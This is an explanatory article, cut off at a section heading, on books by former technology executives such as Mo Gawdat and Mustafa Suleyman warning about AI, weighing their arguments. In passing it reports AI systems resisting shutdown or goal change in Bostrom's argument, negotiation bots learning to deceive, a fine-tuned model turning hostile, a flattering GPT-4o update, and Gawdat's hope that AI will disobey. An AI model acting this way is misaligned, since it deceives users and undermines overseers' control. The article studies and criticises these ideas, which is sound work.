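# Books by former technology executives on the dangers of advanced AI, and their effect on public concern

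## The authors, their books and the ideas they draw on

Since 2021, several former senior executives of Google, Microsoft and other technology companies have written books for general readers about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Mo Gawdat, former business chief of Google's experimental arm, published *Scary Smart* in 2021. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, published *The Coming Wave* in 2023. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, wrote two books on the subject with Henry Kissinger, the former US Secretary of State. Kai-Fu Lee, who ran Google in China, and Reid Hoffman, who co-founded the professional network LinkedIn, also belong to this group, although both are more hopeful than alarmed and respond to fears about AI as much as they share them.

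The author's former job sets these books apart from the wider literature on AI. Each author had held a senior management post at a technology company and had left it by the time the book appeared, even if he had since taken another. Each wrote for people without technical training. On Pan Macmillan's page for *Scary Smart*, Gawdat tells readers "This is a book for you" and says he did not write it for engineers or policy makers.

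The group excludes books by researchers and journalists, such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as well as warnings from current executives. Emad Mostaque is a borderline case. He led the image-generation company Stability AI until March 2024, but his book *The Last Economy* is about economics.

| Author | Senior post | Left | Book | Occupation when it appeared |
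|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mo Gawdat | Chief business officer, Google X | By August 2018 | *Scary Smart* (2021) | Author and podcast host |
| Kai-Fu Lee | President, Google China | September 2009 | *AI 2041* (2021) | Head of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures |
| Eric Schmidt | Chief executive of Google, later executive chairman of its parent Alphabet | 2017 (adviser until 2020) | *The Age of AI* (2021); *Genesis* (2024) | Chairman of a policy group, the Special Competitive Studies Project |
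| Craig Mundie | Chief research and strategy officer, Microsoft | 2014 | *Genesis* (2024) | Businessman, retired from Microsoft |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Co-founder and head of applied AI, DeepMind; vice president, Google | January 2022 | *The Coming Wave* (2023) | Chief executive of Inflection AI |
| Reid Hoffman | Co-founder and chairman, LinkedIn | 2016 (sale to Microsoft) | *Superagency* (2025) | Partner at the investment firm Greylock |

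Only Gawdat wrote alone. Lee worked with the science-fiction writer Chen Qiufan, Suleyman with Michael Bhaskar, and Hoffman with Greg Beato. Schmidt and Kissinger wrote *The Age of AI* with Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist and dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and they wrote *Genesis* with Mundie.

### What "former" means

By the time they wrote their books, some of these executives had moved much further from their old jobs than others. Lee left Google about twelve years before *AI 2041*, and some three years before the image-recognition results of 2012 that set off the present boom in machine learning. Mundie retired ten years before *Genesis*. Both men's knowledge from inside a large company's laboratories was old by then, though Lee had been investing in AI start-ups in the meantime. Gawdat had changed subject. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, introduces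 him as a podcast host and the founder of One Billion Happy, who made happiness his main topic of research after thirty years in technology.

Suleyman fits the description "former executive" least well. He co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and stayed on when Google bought it in 2014. DeepMind placed him on leave in August 2019. Bloomberg's *DeepMind Co-Founder Suleyman Exits Google for VC Firm Greylock* ties the leave to controversy over projects he had led; other press reports described complaints from staff about bullying. He then moved to Google. In Greylock's *Welcome, Mustafa Suleyman*, Hoffman gives his last title there as Vice President of AI Product Management and AI Policy. In March 2022, two months after leaving Google, Suleyman co-founded Inflection AI, which launched a chatbot, Pi, in May 2023. *The Coming Wave* came out that September. *Mustafa Suleyman*, a profile from Harvard's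 Belfer Center, lists him as both chief executive of Inflection and venture partner at Greylock. He had left two companies, but he was building and selling the technology he warned about and had a financial interest in its growth. Six months after the book's publication, Microsoft hired him to run its consumer AI division.

Mustafa Suleyman, who argues for containing AI, co-founded the AI company Inflection with Reid Hoffman, who wrote *Superagency*. MediaPost's *DeepMind Co-Founder Leaves Google To Join VC Firm* identifies Hoffman as a venture capitalist at Greylock and co-founder of LinkedIn.

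Their expertise also varies, so an author described on a cover as a "former Google executive" may be a scientist or a salesman. Only Lee trained as an AI researcher, completing a doctorate on speech recognition in 1988. Schmidt's doctorate was on managing large software projects. Gawdat studied civil engineering, then earned a business degree and rose through sales. Suleyman left Oxford without finishing a degree in philosophy and theology. At DeepMind he directed work that applied the laboratory's methods to mammograms, eye scans and the cooling of Google's data centres.

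### The ideas the books borrow

The argument about AI danger relies on concepts that none of these authors invented. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Authors differ on how capable an AI must be to count as AGI, so two forecasts of AGI may describe quite different machines. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field.

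The step from AGI to superintelligence depends on a feedback loop. Designing AI is intellectual work, so a system as good as its designers could help design a better one, which could do the next round of design better still. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time is 12 + 6 + 3 + … months, which never reaches 24 however many rounds there are. If every round takes a year, progress is steady. People disagree about which pattern is closer to the truth. They dispute whether each gain in ability speeds up the work faster than the remaining problems get harder, and whether experiments and chip factories slow the loop however intelligent the designer is. The singularity is the supposed point after which machines smarter than people make the future unpredictable. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the term and looks forward to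 the event.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that this takes much more than careful instruction, because most goals, once programmers turn them into code, lead to results that nobody foresaw or wanted. His example is a system whose only goal is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Suppose its chance of finding a proof is 60 per cent with the computers it has, 80 per cent with twice as many, and zero if someone switches it off. A system that always picks the plan with the best chance of success will pick one in which it gains more computers, stays on and prevents people from changing its goal, since a version with some other goal would stop looking for the proof. It needs no malice, consciousness or fear of death to do this. Bostrom calls self-preservation and the pursuit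 of resources instrumental goals because they help a system achieve almost any goal.

The reasoning is sound for a machine that weighs plans in this single-minded way, but real systems may not do so. In 2013, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the AI of the day had no such drives, though he granted that machines' goals could change as they became smarter.

Existential risk includes human extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It therefore covers a dictatorship that could never fall, even if it killed few people, but not a terrible war from which the world recovered. People could cause an existential catastrophe by misusing AI. Alignment does not prevent this, because a perfectly obedient system will help a terrorist as readily as a doctor. Several of the former executives worry more about people misusing obedient systems than about systems that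 disobey.

### Bill Joy's essay

The closest precursor to these books is a Wired article, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). In it, Bill Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules) threatened to make humans an endangered species. Joy had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and co-founded Sun Microsystems, a leading computer maker. He said his unease began in the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil and heard him predict that people would become robots or fuse with them.

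Kurzweil then gave Joy part of a forthcoming book. The passage that troubled Joy most was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Kaczynski supposes that people hand more and more decisions to machines because the machines decide better. Eventually society becomes so complex that people can't take the decisions back, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. In this scenario, people lose power without the machines seizing it or anyone choosing to surrender it. Joy called Kaczynski's crimes murderous but still found merit in the argument.

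Joy himself argued mainly that a robot, an engineered organism or a molecular machine might copy itself and spread beyond anyone's control, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large installations, but he expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups and individuals. He added that private companies, under commercial pressure, were developing them almost alone, whereas governments had built the weapons of the twentieth century.

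He considered defensive shields but rejected them as at least as dangerous as the things they would guard against. He proposed "relinquishment" instead, which meant stopping development of the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He cited as precedents the United States' unconditional renunciation of biological weapons and the 1972 and 1993 treaties against biological and chemical weapons. He conceded that inspection would be harder this time, because commercial laboratories have secrets to protect and the same research has both commercial and military uses. He wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle when necessary.

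Joy's forecasts were weaker than his moral case. He thought the breakthrough to molecular "assemblers", machines able to build almost anything atom by atom, was quite likely within twenty years, but it had not happened by 2020. He also expected computers in 2030 to be a million times as powerful as those of 2000, and inferred that an intelligent robot might be possible by then. He gave little argument for the step from faster hardware to intelligence, and admitted that the software he knew was fragile and plainly could not think.

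Joy was still an executive at Sun when he wrote his essay. Wired's author's note identifies him as the company's cofounder and Chief Scientist, and he kept that post until September 2003, according to *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, Reiss's interview in the December 2003 issue of Wired. His position was a large part of the news. Markoff (2000), reporting on the essay as it reached the shops, presented Joy as an unlikely prophet who was breaking ranks with a self-congratulatory industry. Joy took care to say that he was not a Luddite and that he believed in engineering. Two decades later, it became familiar for people who had built the technology to insist that they still loved it even though they feared it.

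### Barrat, Bostrom and the technology leaders

James Barrat, an American writer, brought the argument about machine goals to general readers in *Our Final Invention* (2013). He interviewed researchers, including Kurzweil and Yudkowsky, and opened the book with a human-level system that improves itself into a superhuman one. The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Joy had feared runaway copying, misuse and slow dependence, but Barrat shifted the focus to a single system whose goals its makers cannot correct.

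Bostrom gave the argument its most systematic form a year later in *Superintelligence*. He did not predict when human-level AI would arrive, and thought it might be years or centuries away. But he argued that superintelligence would probably follow soon after, so people had to work out how to control it before building it. He illustrated this with a fable in which sparrows set out to find an owl chick and raise it as a servant. When one sparrow asks how they will tame it, the others reply that finding an egg is hard enough and that taming can wait.

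Bostrom's book is difficult, and some critics thought its arguments poorly supported. The Economist's reviewer complained of speculation built on plausible conjecture but thought the question deserved hard thought. The Guardian's reviewer pointed out that researchers had already promised human-level machines in the 1960s. Technology leaders were more impressed. In August 2014 Elon Musk wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates said in March 2015 that he would "highly recommend" the book, and in the same year Sam Altman, who was about to co-found OpenAI, called it the best thing he had read on the risks of AI. The fear of advanced AI had therefore been respectable among technology leaders for several years by the time Gawdat and Suleyman wrote their books. They brought it to a wider public in plainer language, and unlike Bostrom they were willing to put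 dates on their predictions.

### Before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use without training, on 30 November 2022. *AI 2041*, *Scary Smart* and *The Age of AI* had all appeared the year before; Boktugg, a Swedish book listing, lists the publication date of Gawdat's *Scary Smart* as 16 September 2021. Few readers of those three books had ever talked with a capable machine, so they had to take much on trust. *The Coming Wave* appeared about nine months after ChatGPT, *Genesis* in November 2024 and *Superagency* in January 2025, when publishers could assume that readers had tried the technology themselves.

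Readers learned much more from ChatGPT's release than the authors did. In his interview with Greylock in early 2022, about ten months before the release, Suleyman said that OpenAI's enlarged language models had taken his breath away. He explained how such a model predicts the next word in a sentence, and said that GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, could already write entire plausible paragraphs. He saw GPT-3 as the start of machines communicating with people in human language.

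Barrat reissued *Our Final Invention* in 2023 with a new preface. He was glad that many researchers had come to agree with his warning in the ten years since the first edition. But he wrote that he was frightened because companies had released language models to the public with little control.

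## Mo Gawdat's case for raising machines as children

Gawdat wrote *Scary Smart* for the public, whereas most warnings about AI address the people who build it or could regulate it. He argues that neither group can control AI any longer. He thinks the public can still make it safe by behaving better, because machines will learn their values from what ordinary people do. In the opening pages, which e-bookshelf carries in German, he holds every reader responsible for creating a better future. He then asks the reader to imagine sitting with him at a campfire in 2055, ninety-nine years after the history of AI began.

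### How the argument runs

Gawdat arranges his argument in threes, starting with three "inevitables": AI will happen, machines will become smarter than people, and mistakes will cause harm. On a webcast by the property-finance company Walker & Dunlop, he called AI the true pandemic of our time.

Gawdat thinks nobody can stop AI because its builders face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, so both go ahead even if both would rather stop. He told the interview site Thought Economics that if China builds AI, the United States must too, and if Facebook builds it, Google must. He expects a treaty to fail because somebody will always break it. His example is a drug cartel that kidnaps a couple of scientists and a few developers while everyone else keeps the agreement.

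According to Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, Gawdat argues that machines will outsmart people because people forget, struggle to do several things at once and pass on knowledge slowly, whereas computers can have vast memories and share what they learn almost instantly. He also expected quantum computers, which exploit the behaviour of matter at the atomic scale, to speed up progress enormously, but this part of his case has held up poorly. He cites Google's Sycamore processor, which took 200 seconds to solve a problem that he said would take the fastest ordinary computer 10,000 years. But Google had picked that problem because it is hard for ordinary computers, and solving it does nothing to train an AI system. The language models that later made his prediction that machines will outsmart people seem plausible to the public ran on conventional chips.

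Gawdat expects people with selfish aims to use AI to control markets, sway opinion and build weapons. He also expects programmers to make errors, and machines to misread instructions because people struggle to express what they mean in terms a computer can follow. A system may treat its task as its sole purpose and accept damage that its owners would not have. Even without a disaster, he expects AI to reduce the value of human knowledge and art.

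Gawdat expects the machines to have instincts to preserve themselves, gather resources and seek creative freedom. These resemble the instrumental goals that Bostrom derives from the pursuit of any goal, but Gawdat treats them as marks of an intelligent being. He also expects the machines to have consciousness, emotions and a sense of ethics. He defines consciousness as awareness of one's surroundings and of oneself, and thinks machines already sense their surroundings better than people do. He regards emotions as rational responses to events, so he expects a greater mind to have more of them.

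Gawdat argues that AI is like a child that developers create but everyone else raises. He gives three reasons, all based on how machines learn. First, a conventional program does what its code says, but a deep learning system works out how to do a task from examples, so the code plays a small part. Second, developers cannot trace how the finished system reaches its decisions. Third, the system learns things that nobody set out to teach it, including values, from data that everyone produces.

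Gawdat wants people to change the tasks they give AI, what their conduct teaches it, and how they treat it. In *Mo Gawdat on the unstoppable growth of artificial intelligence*, he asks readers to object publicly to AI that sells, spies, gambles or kills, to praise uses such as translation, and to stop clicking on recommended content. When an irrelevant advertisement keeps appearing, he lets it run to use up the advertiser's budget. He also recommends saying "please" and "thank you" to AI systems, because he thinks they will need to feel loved before they can love people back.

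Each step in Gawdat's argument builds on the earlier ones, so his conclusion depends on all of them, including the disputed claim that machines will have feelings. If AI is inevitable and smarter than people, people can neither stop nor control it. An uncontrolled machine would be dangerous because of its instincts, but people can appeal to it if it also has feelings and ethics. Gawdat then infers who must make the appeal from the facts about how machines learn.

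### The yellow ball

Gawdat traces his fear to a group of robot arms at Google X. Earlier advances had thrilled him, including an AI that found cats in YouTube videos and a confidential briefing by Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind, on software that mastered Atari games within hours. He told Hugo Rifkind of The Times that the company then had the arms learn to pick up children's toys. For weeks he walked past while they fumbled. One day an arm picked up a yellow ball and showed it to the camera. The next day all the arms could do it, and two days after that they could pick up anything. He decided the machines were "very, very fast children", and that they were watching adults who set a terrible example.

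*Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) describes slower progress by a similar group of arms at Google. This is probably the project Gawdat meant, though he did not name it to Rifkind. Between 6 and 14 arms at a time made about 800,000 grasp attempts over two months, or roughly 13,000 a day. Each arm had a two-fingered gripper and an over-the-shoulder camera pointed into a bin of household and office objects. A neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of numbers, used the camera image to estimate the chance that a proposed movement would end in a successful grasp.

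The arms began with random movements, which worked 10 to 30 per cent of the time. Levine's team updated the network four times during the two months, each time using all the attempts made so far. People only swapped the objects and switched the system on. The team then tested the final network and three other methods on objects the arms had never handled.

| Method | Failures in first 10 attempts | Failures in first 30 attempts | Failures in 100 attempts with objects put back |
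|---|---|---|---|
| Random movements | 67.5% | 72.5% | 69% |
| Hand-designed system with depth camera | 32.5% | 50.8% | 35% |
| Network that looks once, then moves | 27.5% | 33.7% | 43% |
| Network that keeps looking as it moves | 10.0% | 17.5% | 20% |

The best method far outperformed the others but still failed about once in every five or six attempts in the longer tests. Its failure rate over the first 30 attempts fell gradually with more data, from 47.5 per cent with about an eighth of the data to 36.7 per cent with a quarter, 25 per cent with half and 17.5 per cent with all of it. A sudden jump could have occurred between those four points, but the arms never became able to pick up every object.

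The paper may still explain part of what Gawdat saw. The arms trained a shared network, so each update could improve all of them at once and make a skill seem to spread overnight. To check a grasp, an arm lifted and then dropped whatever it held, and the system compared photographs of the bin taken before and after the drop. A passer-by could easily have mistaken this check for an arm showing off its ball.

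The comparison with children is weaker. A toddler learns to grasp things in far fewer attempts, while also learning to walk and talk. Levine and colleagues thought their system was unlikely to cope well with shelves, or with robots very different from the ones they used. It learned quickly because many machines practised one narrow skill and pooled the results, which children can't do. That advantage is a good reason to expect surprises from AI, but Gawdat's version makes this result seem much more surprising than it was. IBTimes India exaggerated the story further by cutting his "weeks" to a single week.

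### Who teaches a machine its values

Gawdat's central claim is that machines absorb values from what people write, like and do. This describes the recommendation systems of 2021 fairly well, since social media feeds respond to clicks. Gawdat found that after he clicked on a few videos of women doing squats, his whole feed filled with them. But chatbots, which most people now have in mind when they ask about an AI's values, learn differently.

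A company first trains a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of web pages, books and code. Gawdat described this stage accurately to the investment firm Walter Scott. After this stage, the model can write like an honest person or a swindler, and neither is its default. The company then trains it on examples of good answers and on judgements, by people or other models, of which of two answers is better. It also uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score.

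Much of this later training follows a written standard. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Anthropic issued a new constitution for its chatbot Claude in January 2026 and uses the document to produce training material and to rank possible answers. A small number of employees at these companies therefore have more influence over a chatbot's values than millions of people posting online.

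What people write still has some effect. In *Alignment Pretraining*, a January 2026 paper, Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models from scratch on text with varying amounts of discussion of AI behaviour. More documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse. More documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent, and later training weakened this effect but did not remove it. This is the best experimental support for Gawdat's idea. However, the extra documents were about AI, not human kindness in general, and the researchers produced them artificially, so a developer could do the same even if people behaved no better online.

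Another experiment supports the comparison with a child's upbringing. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. When the user in the examples asked for flawed code to use in a security class, the effect disappeared. The code was equally unsafe in both cases, but the innocent reason for it changed what the model learned. Parents also find that children learn more from a bad example than the particular act, and that the reasons for the act affect what they learn.

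OpenAI has also let users do more of the teaching. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o after adding a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. The model began to flatter people and endorse bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company later said the ratings had weakened the signal that was holding flattery in check. Users had helped teach the model to please them, but OpenAI decided whether to keep the update.

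Politeness to a chatbot has even less effect on its values. The numbers set during its training don't change during a conversation, so a "thank you" has no lasting effect on it unless the company later trains it on the exchange.

The idea of upbringing is most defensible as a description of what developers do. Amanda Askell, who led the writing of Anthropic's constitution, told Time that the task was like discovering that your six-year-old is a genius who would see through any attempt to fool them. The company generally prefers cultivating judgement to listing rules, because rules can't cover every situation. Gawdat makes the same point when he says that parents teach children how to find answers instead of spoon-feeding them. But if developers do most of the parenting, his reason for putting the public in charge no longer holds.

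Gawdat's aim also differs from alignment, in which makers or users choose the goals. He quotes his former wife, Nibal, who said she had no right to make their children what she wanted and was there to help them reach their own potential. This view is attractive for children, who grow up with roughly the same powers as their parents, but applying it to a machine far more powerful than people means accepting whatever the machine turns out to want.

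### What happened to Facebook's chatbots

*Scary Smart* supports its large claims with weak sources. Its reference list relies on videos of Kurzweil and includes the press story that Facebook "shut down" chatbots because they had invented their own language.

The story grew out of a research project on bargaining. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained chatbots to divide up a set of books, hats and balls. Each side had its own secret values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and both scored nothing if they failed to agree. The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised to raise their scores. When both bots kept changing as they practised together, their language drifted from human English, because the score did not reward them for using it properly. The researchers therefore kept one bot fixed in its human-like form and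 mixed more human examples into the other's training.

In the summer of 2017, newspapers described this as a panicked shutdown. Dhruv Batra, a co-author of the paper, called the coverage irresponsible and said that changing an experiment's settings was not the same as unplugging an AI. The team wanted bots that could bargain with people, and a private shorthand would not have worked for that.

Some of the project's bots also learned to deceive, which matters more for Gawdat's argument. They pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so that they could later give it up as a supposed concession. Lewis and colleagues noted that the people in the training conversations had generally been honest. The bots deceived because it helped them to score. The version that pursued points hardest averaged 8.3 points against a bot trained only to imitate people, which averaged 4.2. If machines can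 learn to deceive from honest examples, better human behaviour will not be enough to make them good, because what their developers reward also matters.

### Whether greater intelligence brings better ethics

Gawdat's optimism also depends on the claim that smarter beings tend to be more ethical, which the book illustrates with a diagram of ethics against smartness. He expects a superior AI to find "the righteous answer" to many questions by itself, one that favours abundance and life. He told Thought Economics that the smartest being on Earth is life itself, which makes more tigers and more deer rather than killing tigers to save deer. This view of nature is selective, because nature also produces parasites and has wiped out most of the species that ever lived.

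Gawdat's own examples count against his argument. He notes that people slaughter tens of billions of cows, chickens and sheep every year, and asks what superintelligent cows would think of the human race. People are much more intelligent than chickens, but this has not made people kind to them. The reviewer for the IET, a professional body for engineers, picked out a similar comparison from the book: if AI becomes Einstein and people are flies, what will stop Einstein from swatting them?

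Bostrom had already made the general objection in his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Intelligence helps a system reach its goal but does not make the goal good. A defender of Gawdat could reply that argument and reflection have sometimes made people more moral, as when they turned against slavery, and that an AI trained on human writing learns those arguments too. That may be true, but the AI would have to care about the arguments as well as understand them, and greater intelligence alone does not guarantee that.

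Gawdat has since undermined the claim. TechRider's *VIDEO Mo Gawdat, fostul director de afaceri al Google X* reports a podcast in which he compares a girl raised in the Middle East, who thinks conservative dress is proper, with one raised on Copacabana beach, who thinks the same of a bikini. He says neither view is more intelligent, so ethics rather than intelligence decides whether people do good. Yet in the same conversation he says he can't wait for a smarter being to take charge, because humanity's problems come from its stupidity. These views are consistent only if the smarter being already has good ethics.

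Gawdat's remedy also requires a machine to have feelings of some kind, since it must love its parents, whereas Bostrom's system can be dangerous without feeling anything. When Rifkind questioned him about consciousness, Gawdat said that trees are conscious and that even a pebble is "conscious of gravity". Rifkind thought this was nonsense, since a pebble falls without knowing that it falls. Gawdat also argued that people can measure the effects of things they can't measure directly, such as love. But a system trained on human writing will produce affectionate sentences whether or not it feels affection, so such effects don't show whether it does.

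### Rifkind's objection and the other reviews

Rifkind was convinced of the threat but not of the remedy. Gawdat had already said that the people who use AI, from advertisers to Facebook to warmongers, would not change direction. Rifkind asked why it would be easier for everyone to change if a few thousand people can't. "It's not," Gawdat replied. "But it is the only way."

This concedes the objection. Gawdat's plan does not become workable because others have failed, and it is the last option only if regulation and technical control are hopeless. Gawdat told Thought Economics that no developer confines an AI system to a sealed environment or fits it with tripwires. That was an exaggeration in 2021, and the leading companies now routinely test their models in isolated environments before release. His better argument, which nobody has yet shown to be wrong, is that a machine smarter than its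 makers would find a way through their defences.

The prisoner's dilemma also applies to Gawdat's readers. Anyone who gives up a favourite app makes the whole sacrifice alone, while everybody shares any benefit. Gawdat admits that his own habits make no difference overall, because only a minority behave as he does. His partial answer is that one cheat can ruin a treaty, but a machine that learned from all of humanity would improve a little with each person who changed. However, developers decide what their machines learn from.

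Gawdat's advice to boycott harmful products is sounder, because it doesn't depend on what machines learn. If enough customers refuse to buy a product, the company loses money and may change course. But a boycott works by influencing developers, and Gawdat had argued that competition would keep them from changing.

The IET's reviewer called the book an extended essay and thought Gawdat was well placed to ask what would stop a superior intelligence from disposing of people. The Sunday Times named it a business book of the year. Pan Macmillan quotes several admirers, including Elizabeth Day, who wrote *How to Fail* and calls Gawdat her "life guru", and a doctor who runs a cookery project. The publisher introduces none of them as an AI researcher. On Goodreads, about 65 per cent of some 3,300 ratings gave the book four or five stars and 9 per cent gave it one or two. Such ratings come mostly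 from people who chose to read the book, and they reflect enjoyment more than the soundness of its argument.

### How his view has changed

By 2025 Gawdat was more worried about what people would do with AI than about machines taking over. Gizmodo's *The World Will Enter a 15-Year AI Dystopia in 2027* reports his appearance on the podcast The Diary of a CEO, where he said there was "absolutely nothing wrong with AI" and a lot wrong with humanity's values. He now expected a long dark period in which people would use AI to pursue profit and power, and AI would magnify the harm they already did.

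*Scary Smart* had already listed people with bad intentions among the dangers, and Gawdat had told Rifkind that the top uses of AI were selling, gambling, spying and killing. In 2021, however, he stressed what these uses would teach the machines, which he feared would grow up to be "absolute supervillains". By 2025 he thought people could bring about a dystopia with AI that did exactly what they told it to.

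His remedy changed even more. In 2021 he dismissed regulation as human arrogance and petitions as bureaucracy. In 2025 he wanted the public to press governments to regulate how people use AI. He compared AI to a hammer, arguing that nobody can design one that drives nails but can't kill, so the law punishes the killing instead. This comparison is hard to reconcile with the book, and with his earlier statement to Thought Economics that AI is not a tool. He said then that smashing an ordinary computer with a hammer would only be wasteful, but smashing one with memories and free will would be a crime. If AI systems make their own decisions, laws that govern only their users won't cover all of the danger.

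In Infobae's *Un ex directivo de Google advirtió sobre la concentración de poder* (2026), Gawdat says he worries about what people may order AI to do, and above all about a powerful minority using it for profit or social control. He had once treated governments as too slow and too self-interested to help, but he now wants them to prepare as they did for the pandemic, with support for workers who lose their jobs. He also urges every country to build its own digital infrastructure so that regions such as Latin America and Africa do not become permanently dependent on foreign technology.

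At a recent conference, Gawdat still held that the outcome depends on the values with which people program and use the machines, not on the machines' power, according to Libertatea's *Avertismentul unui fost director Google*. This gives developers a larger role than they had in the book. He has also become more hopeful about machines that disobey. In the podcast that TechRider reported, he predicts that AI will first learn from people and follow their orders, then stop obeying and try to lead. If the greatest danger comes from the people giving the orders, a machine that refuses them could protect everyone else, but only if it has better values than the people it disobeys.

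## Mustafa Suleyman's case for containment

Mustafa Suleyman feared from the start that people would misuse AI, a concern Gawdat came to later. In *The Coming Wave*, written with Michael Bhaskar, he argues that AI and synthetic biology (the design and construction of living things) will give destructive power to people who have never had it, and that governments may be able to stop them only by watching everybody. Like Gawdat, he thinks competition keeps anyone from halting development. But he wants laboratories, companies and states to provide the remedy, and the public mainly to put pressure on them.

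### Why technologies spread

Suleyman describes history as a series of waves, each built around a general-purpose technology. Technologies of this kind, such as farming, writing and electricity, can be used for almost anything. He cites a study that counts only 24 in all of human history. Once such a technology exists, it gets cheaper, people copy it, and other inventors build on it. He calls this kind of spread "technology's historical default" (quoted in esse, 2025, *The Coming Wave*).

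Suleyman (2025) argues in *FROM THE PAGE*, an excerpt released by his publisher, that inventors soon lose control of what they make. He recalls that Thomas Edison meant the phonograph to preserve people's thoughts and help the blind, and was horrified when most people wanted music. Refrigerator makers did not intend to damage the ozone layer. Suleyman calls results that run against a technology's purpose "revenge effects", such as antibiotics becoming less effective when overused.

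Suleyman defines containment as the ability to control, limit and, if need be, close down a technology at any stage of its development or use. By that standard he finds almost no successes. The Ottoman Empire tried to restrict the printing press and failed, an example that Captain Brad Worley of the US Air Force cites in his Air University review, *The Coming Wave*. Nuclear weapons are a partial exception, as Winter (2024) notes in a review for law librarians, also titled *The Coming Wave*.

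### What sets this wave apart

Suleyman expects AI and synthetic biology to be harder to contain than any earlier technology, for four reasons. One is that their effects are asymmetric, so a small attacker can do enormous damage. His example is WannaCry, the computer worm that disabled parts of Britain's National Health Service in 2017. American security services had written the tool behind it, somebody stole or leaked it, and hackers working for North Korea used it in a worldwide attack that cost up to $8 billion. Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old, stopped the worm by spending $10.69 to register a web address he had noticed in its code.

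The technologies also develop very fast, a trait Suleyman calls hyper-evolution. Software already improves quickly, and he expects physical products to follow as scientists design more drugs and materials on computers. He calls the technologies "omni-use" because they serve a very wide range of purposes, good and bad. In 2022, for instance, researchers set a program for finding medicines to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and it produced 40,000 candidates within six hours. The technologies are also increasingly autonomous. Suleyman expects a stage he calls artificial capable intelligence, in which AI can pursue complicated goals with little supervision but is not yet superintelligent. He proposed a "Modern Turing Test", in which an AI has to make money, to show when that stage arrives.

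Profit, national rivalry and prestige drive the technology's development. Winter adds the open culture of research. Suleyman writes that "advantage and control point in opposing directions", because a government that might restrain companies also wants the technology for its army and its economy.

### Catastrophe or surveillance

Suleyman thinks only the nation state could break this pattern, but that it will be weaker by the time it has to. He expects cyberattacks, faked videos and lost jobs to hit governments together, and complains that analysts treat each as a separate problem. He also expects AI to give more power to giant companies and authoritarian governments, while small groups acquire abilities that once required a state. He suggests that many places could come to resemble Hezbollah, which operates both inside and outside Lebanon's institutions.

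Some of Suleyman's evidence that states are weak is careless. In a passage quoted by esse, he writes that the richest 1 per cent of Americans earn just under 50 per cent of national income. Most estimates put their share nearer 20 per cent.

Suleyman argues that doing too little to contain new technology risks catastrophe, but that preventing catastrophe risks dystopia. The dilemma follows from the spread of power, because inspectors can watch a few states that are able to make a weapon, but if anyone with a laboratory bench can make one, somebody has to watch every bench. He expects that a disaster such as an engineered pandemic, or just the obvious possibility of one, would change what people are willing to accept, and that governments would then have the excuse and the tools for surveillance beyond anything in past dictatorships. He also rejects a general halt to new technology, because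 he thinks people need its benefits more than ever.

Control can sometimes be effective without reaching everybody, contrary to what this reasoning assumes. For example, a company that sells made-to-order DNA can screen its customers' orders without anyone spying on their homes. In his practical proposals, Suleyman largely looks for narrower controls like this.

### "Not possible" and "must be possible"

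The opening chapter of *The Coming Wave* is titled "Containment Is Not Possible", and a later one, in deliberate contrast, "Containment Must Be Possible". "Must" here means that containment is needed, which is no evidence that anyone can achieve it. Suleyman reconciles the two titles by saying he believes containment is not possible "in our current world", but that many small improvements might change the world enough to give it a chance. He admits that they may fail. The publicity is less careful, with the book's website advertising an account of "how we can successfully contain" these technologies.

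Suleyman blames inaction partly on "pessimism aversion", the tendency to look away from a conclusion because it is frightening. He describes a seminar where a speaker explained how someone might soon make a new pathogen at home with help from DNA bought online. In a passage that appears in Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman’s The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI*, he recalls that nobody at the seminar wanted to confront what they had heard. He says he had the same habit for too long himself. He regards the usual call for regulation as a form of pessimism aversion too, because it lets people sound concerned while leaving the problem to somebody else. The study guide SuperSummary explains that he does want regulation but thinks it is too slow to be enough by itself.

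Pessimism aversion is a real temptation, but invoking it doesn't prove sceptics wrong, because Suleyman could attribute it to anyone who doubts the danger, whether or not their doubts are sound. He grants that scepticism is not unreasonable when so much is uncertain. The term is also easy to misread. Winter, who admired the book, applies it to people who want to restrict AI, which is nearly the opposite of what Suleyman meant.

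### The ten steps

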